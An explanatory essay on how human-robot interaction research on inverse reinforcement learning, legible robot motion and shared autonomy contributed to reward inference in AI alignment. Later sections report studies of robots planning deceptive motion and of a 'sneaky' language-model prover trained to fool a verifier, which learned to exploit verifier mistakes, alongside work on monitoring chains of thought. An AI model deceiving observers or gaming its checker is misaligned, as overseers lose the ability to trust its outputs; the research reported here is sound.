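# How human-robot interaction research contributed to preference learning and reward inference in AI alignment

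## Human-robot interaction and the inference of rewards from behaviour

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies how people and robots work together, share space and interpret each other's behaviour. Its robots include arms that help clear a table, arms that a person steers with a joystick, and cars that merge into human traffic. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Both fields face the problem of working out what a person wants from what the person does.

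This problem did not arise in much of robotics. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, described most robot motion as purely functional. An industrial arm moves to package parts and a robot vacuum moves to pick up dust, and neither has a partner who must interpret the motion. But two people clearing a table together infer each other's goals from half-finished reaches, and once they know a goal they can predict the rest of the reach. A robot that replaces one of them needs some version of both inferences.

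Remote control creates a similar need to infer what a person wants. Joysticks are noisy and often have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm they steer, which makes direct control tedious. The robot could finish the movement itself, but Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) pointed out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that it often has no advance information about which object the user wants. Engineers therefore had to compute the user's goal during the movement.

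Researchers also inferred rewards from behaviour because rewards are hard to specify by hand. Engineers usually tell a robot what to do through a reward function, which scores states or behaviours, and design the robot to maximise the total score. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians, and few drivers could put a number on each. Abbeel and Ng also reported, from their own work on robots and conversations with engineers in industry, that people often adjusted rewards by hand until the machine behaved as intended.

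Alignment researchers later took up the same problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined "value alignment", and justified it by both the long-term future of AI and the short-term needs of self-driving cars, personal assistants and human-robot interaction. These two reasons leave open whether human-robot interaction research produced results that alignment now uses, and whether the researchers did so without catastrophic-risk motivation (the aim of preventing very large harms from advanced AI). If both are true, some alignment research gets done for ordinary engineering reasons, whether or not anyone worries about catastrophe. The first question depends on what the methods do, and nearly all of them use a few shared definitions.

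### A kitchen robot as a decision problem

Suppose a household robot has to carry a mug of coffee from the kitchen counter to a table where someone is working. An open laptop is directly between the counter and the table.

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state records everything relevant at one moment, such as where the gripper is, whether it holds the mug and where the laptop stands. An action is a small movement of the arm. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, so it can include a small chance of a spill. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps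 away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, here the path of the arm from counter to table. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every state. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies from experience of rewards.

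Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the behaviour. Three will do for the kitchen: whether the mug arrives, the length of the path in metres, and the number of seconds that the mug spends above the laptop. Let the weights be 4, −1 and −2. The straight path is one metre long and spends one second above the laptop, so (leaving discounting aside) it earns 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. A detour of two metres avoids the laptop and earns 4 − 2 = 2. With a reward of this form, the value of any policy π is

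V(π) = w · μ(π),

where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of feature totals that the policy collects on average, which Abbeel and Ng called its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are.

In a Markov decision process the machine can observe the whole state, but in practice it often cannot. The robot's camera shows the mug and the laptop, but no sensor shows whether the person wants the coffee at the table or at a desk across the room. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case. The machine holds a belief, a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe, and its policy chooses actions based on that belief. Javdani and colleagues modelled joystick control as a POMDP by adding the user's goal to the state, treating everything else as known, and counting each joystick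 input as an observation that shifts the belief. If a kitchen robot's belief is 70% table and 30% desk, and both lie ahead of it, it can start by moving forward without committing to either.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning learns behaviour from a reward function. It came from machine learning, not from human-robot interaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) uses his definition, in which the task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. According to a tutorial on LessWrong, Russell hoped to reverse-engineer the rewards of humans and animals, which nobody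 can observe directly, and to help machines learn tasks from demonstrations.

The argument for recovering the reward from demonstrations, rather than copying them, is that a copied policy breaks easily. Arora and Doshi explain that even a change in the environment's noise can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function stays valid. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the kitchen, a robot that has memorised the detour will carry the coffee straight over it, whereas a robot with a penalty for being above the laptop can plan a new path.

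Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. They began by characterising every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. Jordan Alexander sets out the condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Let the reward depend only on the state, and let a₁ stand for the action that the expert takes. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

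(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every state.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state, I is the identity matrix, and each P is a table of transition probabilities. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of every state under the expert's policy. The first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to a future at least as good as any other action would. It is linear in R, so linear programming can search the rewards that satisfy it.

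Far too many rewards make the observed behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Suppose the person in the kitchen fetches their own coffee every morning and always takes the detour. Let a be the penalty per metre and b the penalty per second above the laptop. The detour earns 4 − 2a and the straight path earns 4 − a − b, so the detour is at least as good whenever b is at least as large as a. Penalties of a = 1 and b = 2 fit this behaviour, but so do 1 and 200, or 0 and 0. Observing the same choice on more mornings would not help distinguish between them.

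The differences begin to matter when the kitchen changes. If new furniture makes the detour ten metres long, a robot with penalties of 1 and 2 scores the detour at −6 and the straight path at 1, so it carries the coffee over the laptop. A robot with penalties of 1 and 200 still takes the detour, so confusing 2 with 200 can do harm. Some other ambiguities are harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the optimal policy.

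Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the many rewards that fit the behaviour. They preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin, which excludes the zero reward, and rewards that are small and equal to zero in most states. Both are sensible ways to pick one answer, but neither is based on anything the person did. In the kitchen example, the preference for wide margins alone would raise the laptop penalty to whatever limit the programmer allowed.

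### Matching behaviour without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided much of the difficulty with a method that does not need to find the true weights. If value equals w · μ(π), a machine whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's will do as well as the demonstrator under those weights, whatever they are.

Their algorithm first estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations from recorded trajectories and picks an arbitrary starting policy. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below a small threshold ε. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's, and so earns within ε of the demonstrator's reward. The number of demonstrations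 their theorem requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which makes a compact list of features useful.

Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a simulated car on a motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm appeared to reproduce every style, though this was judged by eye because there was no true reward to score it against. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty style. Other weights were less informative. A driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars had no stated preference between the left and right lanes, yet the weights for that style were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their guarantee covers performance but not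 the weights. It also applies only to the environment of the demonstrations, so it does not cover the kitchen with the new furniture.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, worked on outdoor mobile robots, where a planner needs a cost for every patch of ground and engineers were setting those costs by hand. (A cost is a negative reward.) They wanted a reward that would carry over to new maps and new destinations. Their method looks for weights under which each demonstrated path beats every alternative path by a margin, and the required margin grows with the difference between the two:

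w · f(demonstrated path) ≥ w · f(other path) + L(other path).

Here f is a path's list of feature totals, and L can be as simple as the number of places on the other path that the teacher did not visit. The zero reward does not satisfy this condition, because zero would have to be at least as large as a positive number. The method chooses the smallest weights that satisfy the condition, but it allows violations with a penalty.

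Ratliff and colleagues used a single example path drawn on a satellite image to train a planner to keep to the road in a part of the map it had not seen. A different example path trained it to stay hidden among trees. They also trained a classifier, using laser data collected by helicopter, to predict the teacher's next step directly. The classifier was right 70 to 85% of the time, but the paths it produced matched the teacher's poorly. This is good evidence for learning a reward and letting a planner choose the route, although the comparison involved only one kind of terrain and they had found the classifier's features hard to design.

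Both approaches have trouble with inconsistent people. Suppose the person takes the detour on Monday but, late for a meeting on Tuesday, goes straight over the laptop. Monday's path requires b to exceed a by a margin and Tuesday's requires the reverse, so no weights fit both. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues raised this objection to maximum margin planning in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They wrote that the method does badly when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They added that this happens often, either because people act imperfectly or because the planner's map leaves out something that mattered to them.

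### The noisily rational model

The remedy was to build mistakes into the model of the person. The noisily rational model assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward).

The probability that the person chooses an option is exp(β × reward) for that option divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In the kitchen, the detour has a reward of 2 and the straight path a reward of 1. At β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the person takes the detour 7.39/10.11, or 73%, of the time. At β = 3 the exponentials are 403.4 and 20.1, and the person takes the detour 95% of the time. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to take either path, and as β grows the probability of taking the detour approaches 100%.

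The result depends only on the difference in reward multiplied by β. Rewards of 4 and 2 at β = 0.5 give the same 73%. Nobody can therefore tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones by their choices alone. Real people also depart systematically from the formula, which matters for every method that relies on it.

The formula runs from rewards to choices. Bayes' rule turns it round:

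P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward).

Suppose the robot initially considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, the person minds about the laptop, and the weights are 4, −1 and −2 as before. Under the second, the laptop makes no difference and the weights are 4, −1 and 0, so the straight path earns 3 and the detour 2. With β = 1, a person who minds takes the detour 73% of the time, and a person who does not mind takes it 27% of the time. After the robot sees one detour, its belief that the person minds rises from 50% to 73%. A second detour raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. If the person then goes straight over the laptop, the lapse that left the margin methods without a consistent answer, the belief only falls back to 88%.

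Ramachandran and Amir built this into inverse reinforcement learning. In a task with many steps, an action's value depends on where it leads as well as on its immediate reward. They therefore replaced the reward in the formula with Q*, the total expected reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. Their method outputs a probability distribution over reward functions, which they argued is the right kind of answer to the problem. In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three states, including the one it is already in. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour, so a method that reports a single answer has to discard two reasonable ones.

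This version still leaves the reward ambiguous, but the designer has to state assumptions about it openly in the prior, the probabilities assigned to possible rewards before any behaviour is observed. A designer who expects most states to be neutral can use a prior concentrated near zero, while one who expects a few valuable goal states can use a prior with peaks at both ends of the scale. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior concentrated near zero, so the earlier rules of thumb had amounted to an unstated assumption about what rewards look like.

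Another of their theorems shows that a machine can find the policy with the smallest expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighted by its belief in each, and acting optimally for the average. After one detour in the kitchen, the average laptop weight is 0.73 × (−2), or about −1.46. The straight path then scores 1.54 and the detour scores 2, so the robot takes the detour. The theorem treats the belief as fixed, so it leaves out the value of learning more before acting.

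In experiments on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came much closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But the experimenters used simulated demonstrators that they had made slightly suboptimal, so the result is little evidence of how well the method handles human error.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reached almost the same formula from another direction. They started from feature matching and observed that it too leaves many answers, since many different distributions over paths have the same average feature totals. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that expresses no preference among paths beyond what matching the features requires. That distribution has the form

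P(path) ∝ exp(w · f(path)),

which is the noisily rational model applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with those that the model predicts. If the model expects the mug to spend more time above the laptop than the person's mug does, the penalty goes up. For demonstrations in a world without randomness this search has no false summits, so it finds the best weights.

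Applying the formula to whole paths instead of single actions changes the probability of each route. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. In a model that chooses action by action, the driver first picks between two roads, so the separate route has a 50% probability and the other two have 25% each. The path model gives each route a probability of one third.

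The researchers tested the method on position data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and had them predict the other routes from their start and end points. The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning, 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that took the fastest route. The gains are modest, but the data came from real people at work, who did not always behave consistently.

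Behaviour also provides more information about rewards under a noisy model than under an optimal one. If the person in the kitchen takes the detour on 73% of mornings, the formula at β = 1 implies that b exceeds a by 1, whereas the optimality condition implies only that b is at least as large as a. Some ambiguity remains, because different reward functions can lead to the same noisy policy in a given environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) characterised all such functions and showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. In the kitchen, this means watching the same person again after the furniture arrives. Skalse and Abate (2024) raise a more basic problem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Every method needs a model of how behaviour follows from preferences, but the true relationship in people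 is very complex, and more data will not correct a model that gets it wrong.

### From rewards to goals

For human-robot interaction, the most useful product of this work was a by-product of the taxi study. Once a model gives the probability of a path for each destination, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each destination from the part of the path driven so far:

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | destination) × P(destination).

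A taxi that has gone some way west is probably not heading for the east of the city, because that route would be very inefficient. The same reasoning can be used to infer the goal of an arm reaching across a table or a hand moving a joystick. Javdani and colleagues used it to infer which object a user wanted to grasp. Dragan and Srinivasa used it for the opposite case, in which a person watches a robot and tries to tell where it is going.

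Cognitive scientists had developed a similar idea to explain how people understand each other's actions. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people do this by inverse planning, in which they assume that others plan sensibly and work back from an action to the goal that would explain it. Arora and Doshi describe this as inferring a person's goal in a Markov decision process, which makes it closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Dragan and Srinivasa drew on this theory and on older psychology experiments in which infants showed surprise when an action did not fit its apparent goal. They also cited evidence that people expect efficient, goal-directed behaviour from robots as well as from each other, which gave them grounds for using the exponential formula to model the person watching the robot.

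## Robot motion planned so that people can tell the goal

When a robot arm reaches towards two cups close together, a person working beside it needs to know which one it will take. Motion is legible if it lets a watcher infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that these properties are different and often conflict, whereas many roboticists had assumed that predictable motion is automatically legible.

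Predictability and legibility conflict because a watcher judges predictability by imagining the motion that would suit a known goal, but reads a legible motion by working out the goal from the movement. A straight reach to the right-hand cup is what someone who knows the goal would expect, but its first half looks much like a straight reach to the left-hand cup. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with the way people write quickly and habitually in a diary but more carefully in a note that someone else has to read.

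### Scoring a motion by what a watcher would infer

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of the person watching it. Dragan and Srinivasa used the noisily rational formula with the robot in the place of the person, so a watcher considers a path less likely the higher its cost C. An exact calculation of the watcher's belief would include every way the robot could finish its reach, which is too much to compute for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore included only the lowest-cost way, an approximation they had worked out in 2012 for remote control.

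Suppose the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. The watcher's belief in a goal G is then

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]).

V_G(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the same quantity for the start, S. The term in square brackets therefore measures how much cost the motion so far has added compared with the best route from S to G. P(G) is the probability the watcher assigns to G being the goal before the robot moves.

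Two cups stand on a table, both 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand. Cup A is 10 cm to the right of the centre line and cup B is 10 cm to the left, so the straight route to either is 41.2 cm long. The robot wants cup A and swings out to the right. When its hand is 20 cm forward, it is 17 cm to the right of centre and has travelled 26.2 cm. From there it is 21.2 cm from A and 33.6 cm from B, so the swing has added 6.2 cm to the best route to A and 18.6 cm to the best route to B. If each 6.2 cm counts as one unit, the additions are 1 unit and 3 units. The exponentials of -1 and -3 are 0.368 and 0.050, so a watcher with equal priors gives A a probability of 0.368/0.418, or about 88%. If the hand had gone straight towards A, then 20 cm forward it would have added nothing to the best route to A and 0.7 units to the best route to B, and the watcher would give A 67%.

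A legible motion should produce high confidence early, because a collaborator can use the information only while there is still time to act on it. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score is the average probability that the watcher gives the true goal G*, with more weight on the early part of the motion:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt.

One choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion. If the hand moves forward steadily and we check the watcher's belief at four moments, the two reaches compare as follows.

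| Distance forward | Weight | Belief in A, straight reach | Belief in A, reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 3 | 56% | 70% |
| 20 cm | 2 | 67% | 88% |
| 30 cm | 1 | 83% | 92% |

The straight reach scores 0.59 and the swinging reach scores 0.68, at the price of 6.2 cm of extra travel.

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner searches for a high-scoring motion by starting from the most predictable path and repeatedly shifting the whole path a little in whichever direction raises the score. Their cost function was the sum of squared velocities, which is also lowest for a straight reach. With that cost function and two possible goals, the score always rises when a point on the path moves away from the wrong goal, so the path bulges outwards. Animators call this exaggeration, one of Disney's twelve principles of animation. Some earlier roboticists had built such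 principles into their robots' motion by hand. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a 2015 doctoral thesis, Dragan stressed that the exaggeration here came from maximising the probability of the right inference and had not been programmed in.

The same calculation makes the bulge grow when the goals are closer together, because a straight reach is then more ambiguous. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the most legible path is straight, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring object. Near an obstacle, the planner may move the arm closer to the obstacle than a watcher would expect if that helps to distinguish the goals. A person nearby might prefer a wider clearance, but the legibility score alone does not reward it.

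### What watchers inferred

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas against the judgement of 432 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants watched videos of one of three characters reaching for one of two nearby objects. The characters were a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human whose head was cropped out so that gaze would not reveal the goal. For each character, the formulas ranked one reach as more predictable and another as more legible.

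To measure legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they came. Legible reaches had a mean score of 6.75, against 5.73 for predictable ones, while guessing at a random moment would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of motion accounted for only 2% of the variation in scores (eta squared = .02). The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB but weaker for the human. People watching the human's exaggerated reach were usually right but took longer to answer, perhaps because they have firm expectations about how people move and lose confidence when someone moves differently.

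A separate group of participants judged predictability by drawing the path they expected, then watching a reach and rating from 1 to 7 how well it matched. On average, they rated the predictable reach 0.8 points higher than the legible one, again with an eta squared of .02. The result held for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa report that it also held for the human, but the p-value they print is 0.28, probably a misprint for 0.028. It did not hold for HERB, whose legible reach matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one.

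The researchers then asked five people with no technical background how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the same path, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB would move one joint at a time, a fourth that it would grasp the bottle from above, and a fifth that it would push against the other object for support. Each person had a different cost function in mind, while the formula had assumed one for everybody.

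To move predictably, a robot must infer what cost each watcher believes the robot is optimising, which is itself a reward inference problem. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested learning this cost from the watcher's own demonstrations, using the inverse reinforcement learning methods of Abbeel and Ng, Ratliff and colleagues, and Ziebart and colleagues. They also tried teaching people to expect the robot's motion by showing them more of it. This helped with the squared-velocity cost but worked poorly with less natural costs.

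### Limits on exaggeration

With two goals and the squared-velocity cost, a wider swing always raises the legibility score, so an unrestricted planner will eventually send the arm on an absurd detour. The formula divides the watcher's belief among the listed goals only, which leaves no option except that the robot is heading for one cup or the other, however strange the motion becomes. A real person may conclude that the robot has broken down or is doing something else.

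Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by limiting how unpredictable the planned path could be. Their planner maximises legibility while keeping the path's cost C below a fixed bound, and they called the set of paths within that bound a trust region. A bound at the lowest possible cost allows only the predictable path, and raising the bound allows more exaggerated paths.

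In their 2014 paper, they tested seven bounds with the dot character: the minimum, and six that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people, showed each a single motion, and got 297 usable answers. The bound had a much larger effect (eta squared of .2) than the type of motion had in the first study. People read the motion significantly better than the predictable path at every bound of 20 or more, and the mean score was highest at 40.

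They had expected the score to fall once the exaggeration passed some bound, but it did not fall significantly, even at 320. With very exaggerated motion, most people stopped the video almost at once, while others waited until the robot had almost arrived. This split may explain the result, because the score could miss confusion in the middle of the motion.

A follow-up with 90 people tested for that confusion directly. Participants saw only the first half of a motion, then guessed the goal, rated their confidence, and rated how strongly they believed the robot was going for neither object. Confidence, counted as negative when the guess was wrong, was higher at a bound of 40 than at 320. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.45 for this comparison, but the test statistic beside it, t(57) = 2.43, is too large for that p-value.) Participants also believed much more strongly at 320 that the robot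 was going for neither object. Optimising past the range where the model of the watcher held had made the motion more confusing to people, even though the formula scored it as more legible.

Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledged that the bound prevents this failure without correcting the model. The value of 40 also does not carry over to other robots or tasks. The two researchers left open how to find the right bound for a new situation, but suggested learning it from the user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is.

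### Legible motion in a shared task

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders next to a real, moving robot arm, which is much harder than watching a video. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour from bins. A person who could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for could start collecting the ingredients sooner.

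Each participant worked with predictable, legible and "functional" robot motion. The functional motion came from a standard planner that searches at random for any path without collisions. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible, so the comparison shows how badly an ordinary planner can do rather than how it does on average. They tested the motions on the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

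For that order, people identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Total task time was also slightly shorter, but not significantly. Videos showed that some people inferred the right cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to make sure. When the cups were far apart, legible motion did not help, because the straight reach was already clear.

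Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. Ratings of trust, fluency and comfort were clearly lower for functional motion than for legible or predictable motion, which did not differ significantly from each other. The study gives good evidence that legible motion helps people recognise the goal sooner in an ambiguous task, but much weaker evidence that it improves the rest of the collaboration.

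People also misjudged what they had expected. They tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable than the straight one, and some said the straight reach went towards the wrong cup at first. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not have to infer the goal chose the straight reach as the better match to their expectations about 70% of the time. It seems that people who could work easily with a motion came to believe they had expected it. Some also thought the functional motion was purposeful, though it was partly random. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it had "tricked" them.

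Later evidence casts doubt on exaggeration as a general technique. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, first normally and then so that an observer could tell which one they wanted (half did this in the opposite order). Few exaggerated noticeably. When participants were trying to show their goal, their reaches took 750 milliseconds on average, up from 650, and they opened their hands relatively earlier and often changed their grip.

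Kebüde and colleagues then showed 30 people videos of a simulated robot that used different combinations of these cues. The score was the fraction of the video that a person watched before answering correctly, with wrong answers counted as 1, so lower was better. Exaggeration alone worsened the score from 0.53 to 0.63, but all four cues together, including exaggeration, gave the best score, 0.44. The researchers suggested that exaggeration alone might have done badly because the viewpoint was fixed and the screen conveyed depth poorly. They modelled the robot's path on one participant's movements instead of optimising it for legibility, so the experiment did not test Dragan and Srinivasa's planner. It does show that exaggeration can mislead when the planner does not account for where the watcher is standing.

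### Motion that misleads

A robot that can predict what people will infer can also choose motion that makes them infer the wrong thing. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used the same formula for the watcher's belief and had the planner minimise the probability of the true goal instead of maximising it:

minimise ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) dt.

When there are two possible goals, a robot can deceive an observer by exaggerating its motion towards the wrong one and turning back late. A planner can also keep the two goals as equally likely to the observer as possible, which sends the robot up the middle, or make each goal seem more likely in turn, which produces a path that swings between them.

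All three strategies had already appeared in deceptive paths that six volunteers drew for the dot. Of these drawings, 67% exaggerated towards the wrong goal, 14% switched between goals and 5% stayed ambiguous. The formula favours exaggeration because heading for the wrong goal keeps the watcher's belief in the true goal lowest throughout. Exaggeration also deceived watchers most in a test with 313 people. In another test, with 234 people, the planner's path misled watchers about as well as a professional animator's. Near the end, a volunteer's path misled them more than either by hovering around the wrong goal.

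In a further test, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle a real robot would take and grab it first. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, the players rated it a better opponent but trusted it less. Seven thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two attributed it to a programmer and three to the mechanics of the arm, for example that the robot "had to stretch its arm out". The sample was small, but these explanations suggest that people may not recognise deception even after it has worked.

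The trick weakens with repetition, because if the robot always heads for the decoy, a player can choose the other bottle. The researchers modelled this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The robot's best strategy is to signal the true goal half the time and the false one the other half.

The researchers had harmless uses in mind, such as games, sport and physiotherapy, as well as military ones. They also pointed out that a robot with this model of the watcher can detect when an ordinary motion would give a false impression and choose a different motion. The robot can use the same model to inform or to mislead, depending on its objective.

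### The observer model in alignment

Alignment research could take from this work the idea of a machine that models what people infer about it and takes those inferences into account when it acts. In inverse reinforcement learning by itself, the machine observes a demonstrator who need not know that it exists. In legible motion, the person is also an observer, whose beliefs depend on what the robot does. Dragan later co-authored *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the roles are reversed and a person may choose actions to teach the robot what they want.

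The word "legibility" has since become common in research on language models, where it refers to text that people or weaker models can follow. Dragan and Srinivasa reported that by 2014 Stefanie Tellex and colleagues had used the mathematics behind legible robot motion to generate robots' requests for help in ordinary language. But the recent research on language models mostly has other origins.

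In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied how to make solutions to grade-school maths problems legible, meaning that their reasoning is clear and easy to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to write solutions. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, although that finding comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

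They cite the 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa only as an example of what legibility means in robotics. They credit their method to an earlier prover-verifier game by Cem Anil and colleagues and to interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover. Legible motion shows people what a robot is trying to do, but their aim is to let a reader tell whether a solution is right, however the model arrived at it.

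Even so, both groups ran into similar problems. Training a prover only for correct answers made its solutions hard for people to check, much as planning an arm's motion only for efficiency can leave its goal unclear. The helpful and sneaky provers use one model of the observer for opposite purposes, as legible and deceptive motion do. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover for the verifier's score alone, it learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and its accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those mistakes generally delayed the collapse. The legibility planner had failed in the same way when it optimised beyond the range where its model of the observer held, but Dragan and Srinivasa restricted the planner instead.

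Other researchers apply the word "legibility" to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind define legibility as whether a person can read and follow that reasoning, and have a language model grade it from 0 to 4. They want people to remain able to spot an intention to misbehave, which is closer to the purpose of legible motion than checking sums is. But their review of related work covers only language models, and their grade does not measure how soon a reader could infer the intention.

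The measure most like the robot score comes from Carnegie Mellon, where Dragan and Srinivasa did their work. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) give a weaker model progressively longer opening portions of a strong model's reasoning and record whether the weaker model reaches the correct answer from each. Their main score averages this success over all the portions, just as the robot score averages the watcher's belief over the growing path, but it gives no extra weight to early portions. A separate measure penalizes a model for giving away the answer at the start, whereas a robot that revealed its goal at the start would get the highest possible score.

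The resemblance appears to be a coincidence. Roytburg and colleagues discuss several conflicting definitions of legibility, all from research on language models, and cite none of Dragan's papers on robot motion. They do cite a 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought that has Dragan among its many authors, so one of the originators of legible robot motion has also worked on the newer problem.

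## Shared autonomy: helping a user whose goal is uncertain

A person steering a robot arm by remote control has to correct its course constantly, and often stops, restarts or bumps into the table. Shared autonomy makes this easier by combining the person's input with the robot's own planning. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, traced the idea to Goertz's 1963 work on remote-controlled arms for handling radioactive material. They also recalled Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that irritated many users by offering help whatever they were doing. The robot has to infer the person's goal from their input, then decide how much to help when that inference may be wrong.

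### Policy blending

By 2012, engineers had tried many kinds of assistance. Some gave the robot permanent control of one part of the motion, such as the angle of a cylinder on its way into a socket. Others let the robot take over near the target, or never let it take over completely. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that one formula covers these methods, and called it policy blending:

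robot's action = (1 − α)U + αP.

U is the user's command, P is the command the robot's planner would give for the predicted goal, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the user commands the robot's hand to move straight ahead at 10 cm per second, while the planner would move it to the right at the same speed. With α = 0.3, the hand moves ahead at 7 cm per second and to the right at 3 cm per second. At α = 0 the user has direct control, and at α = 1 the robot is fully autonomous.

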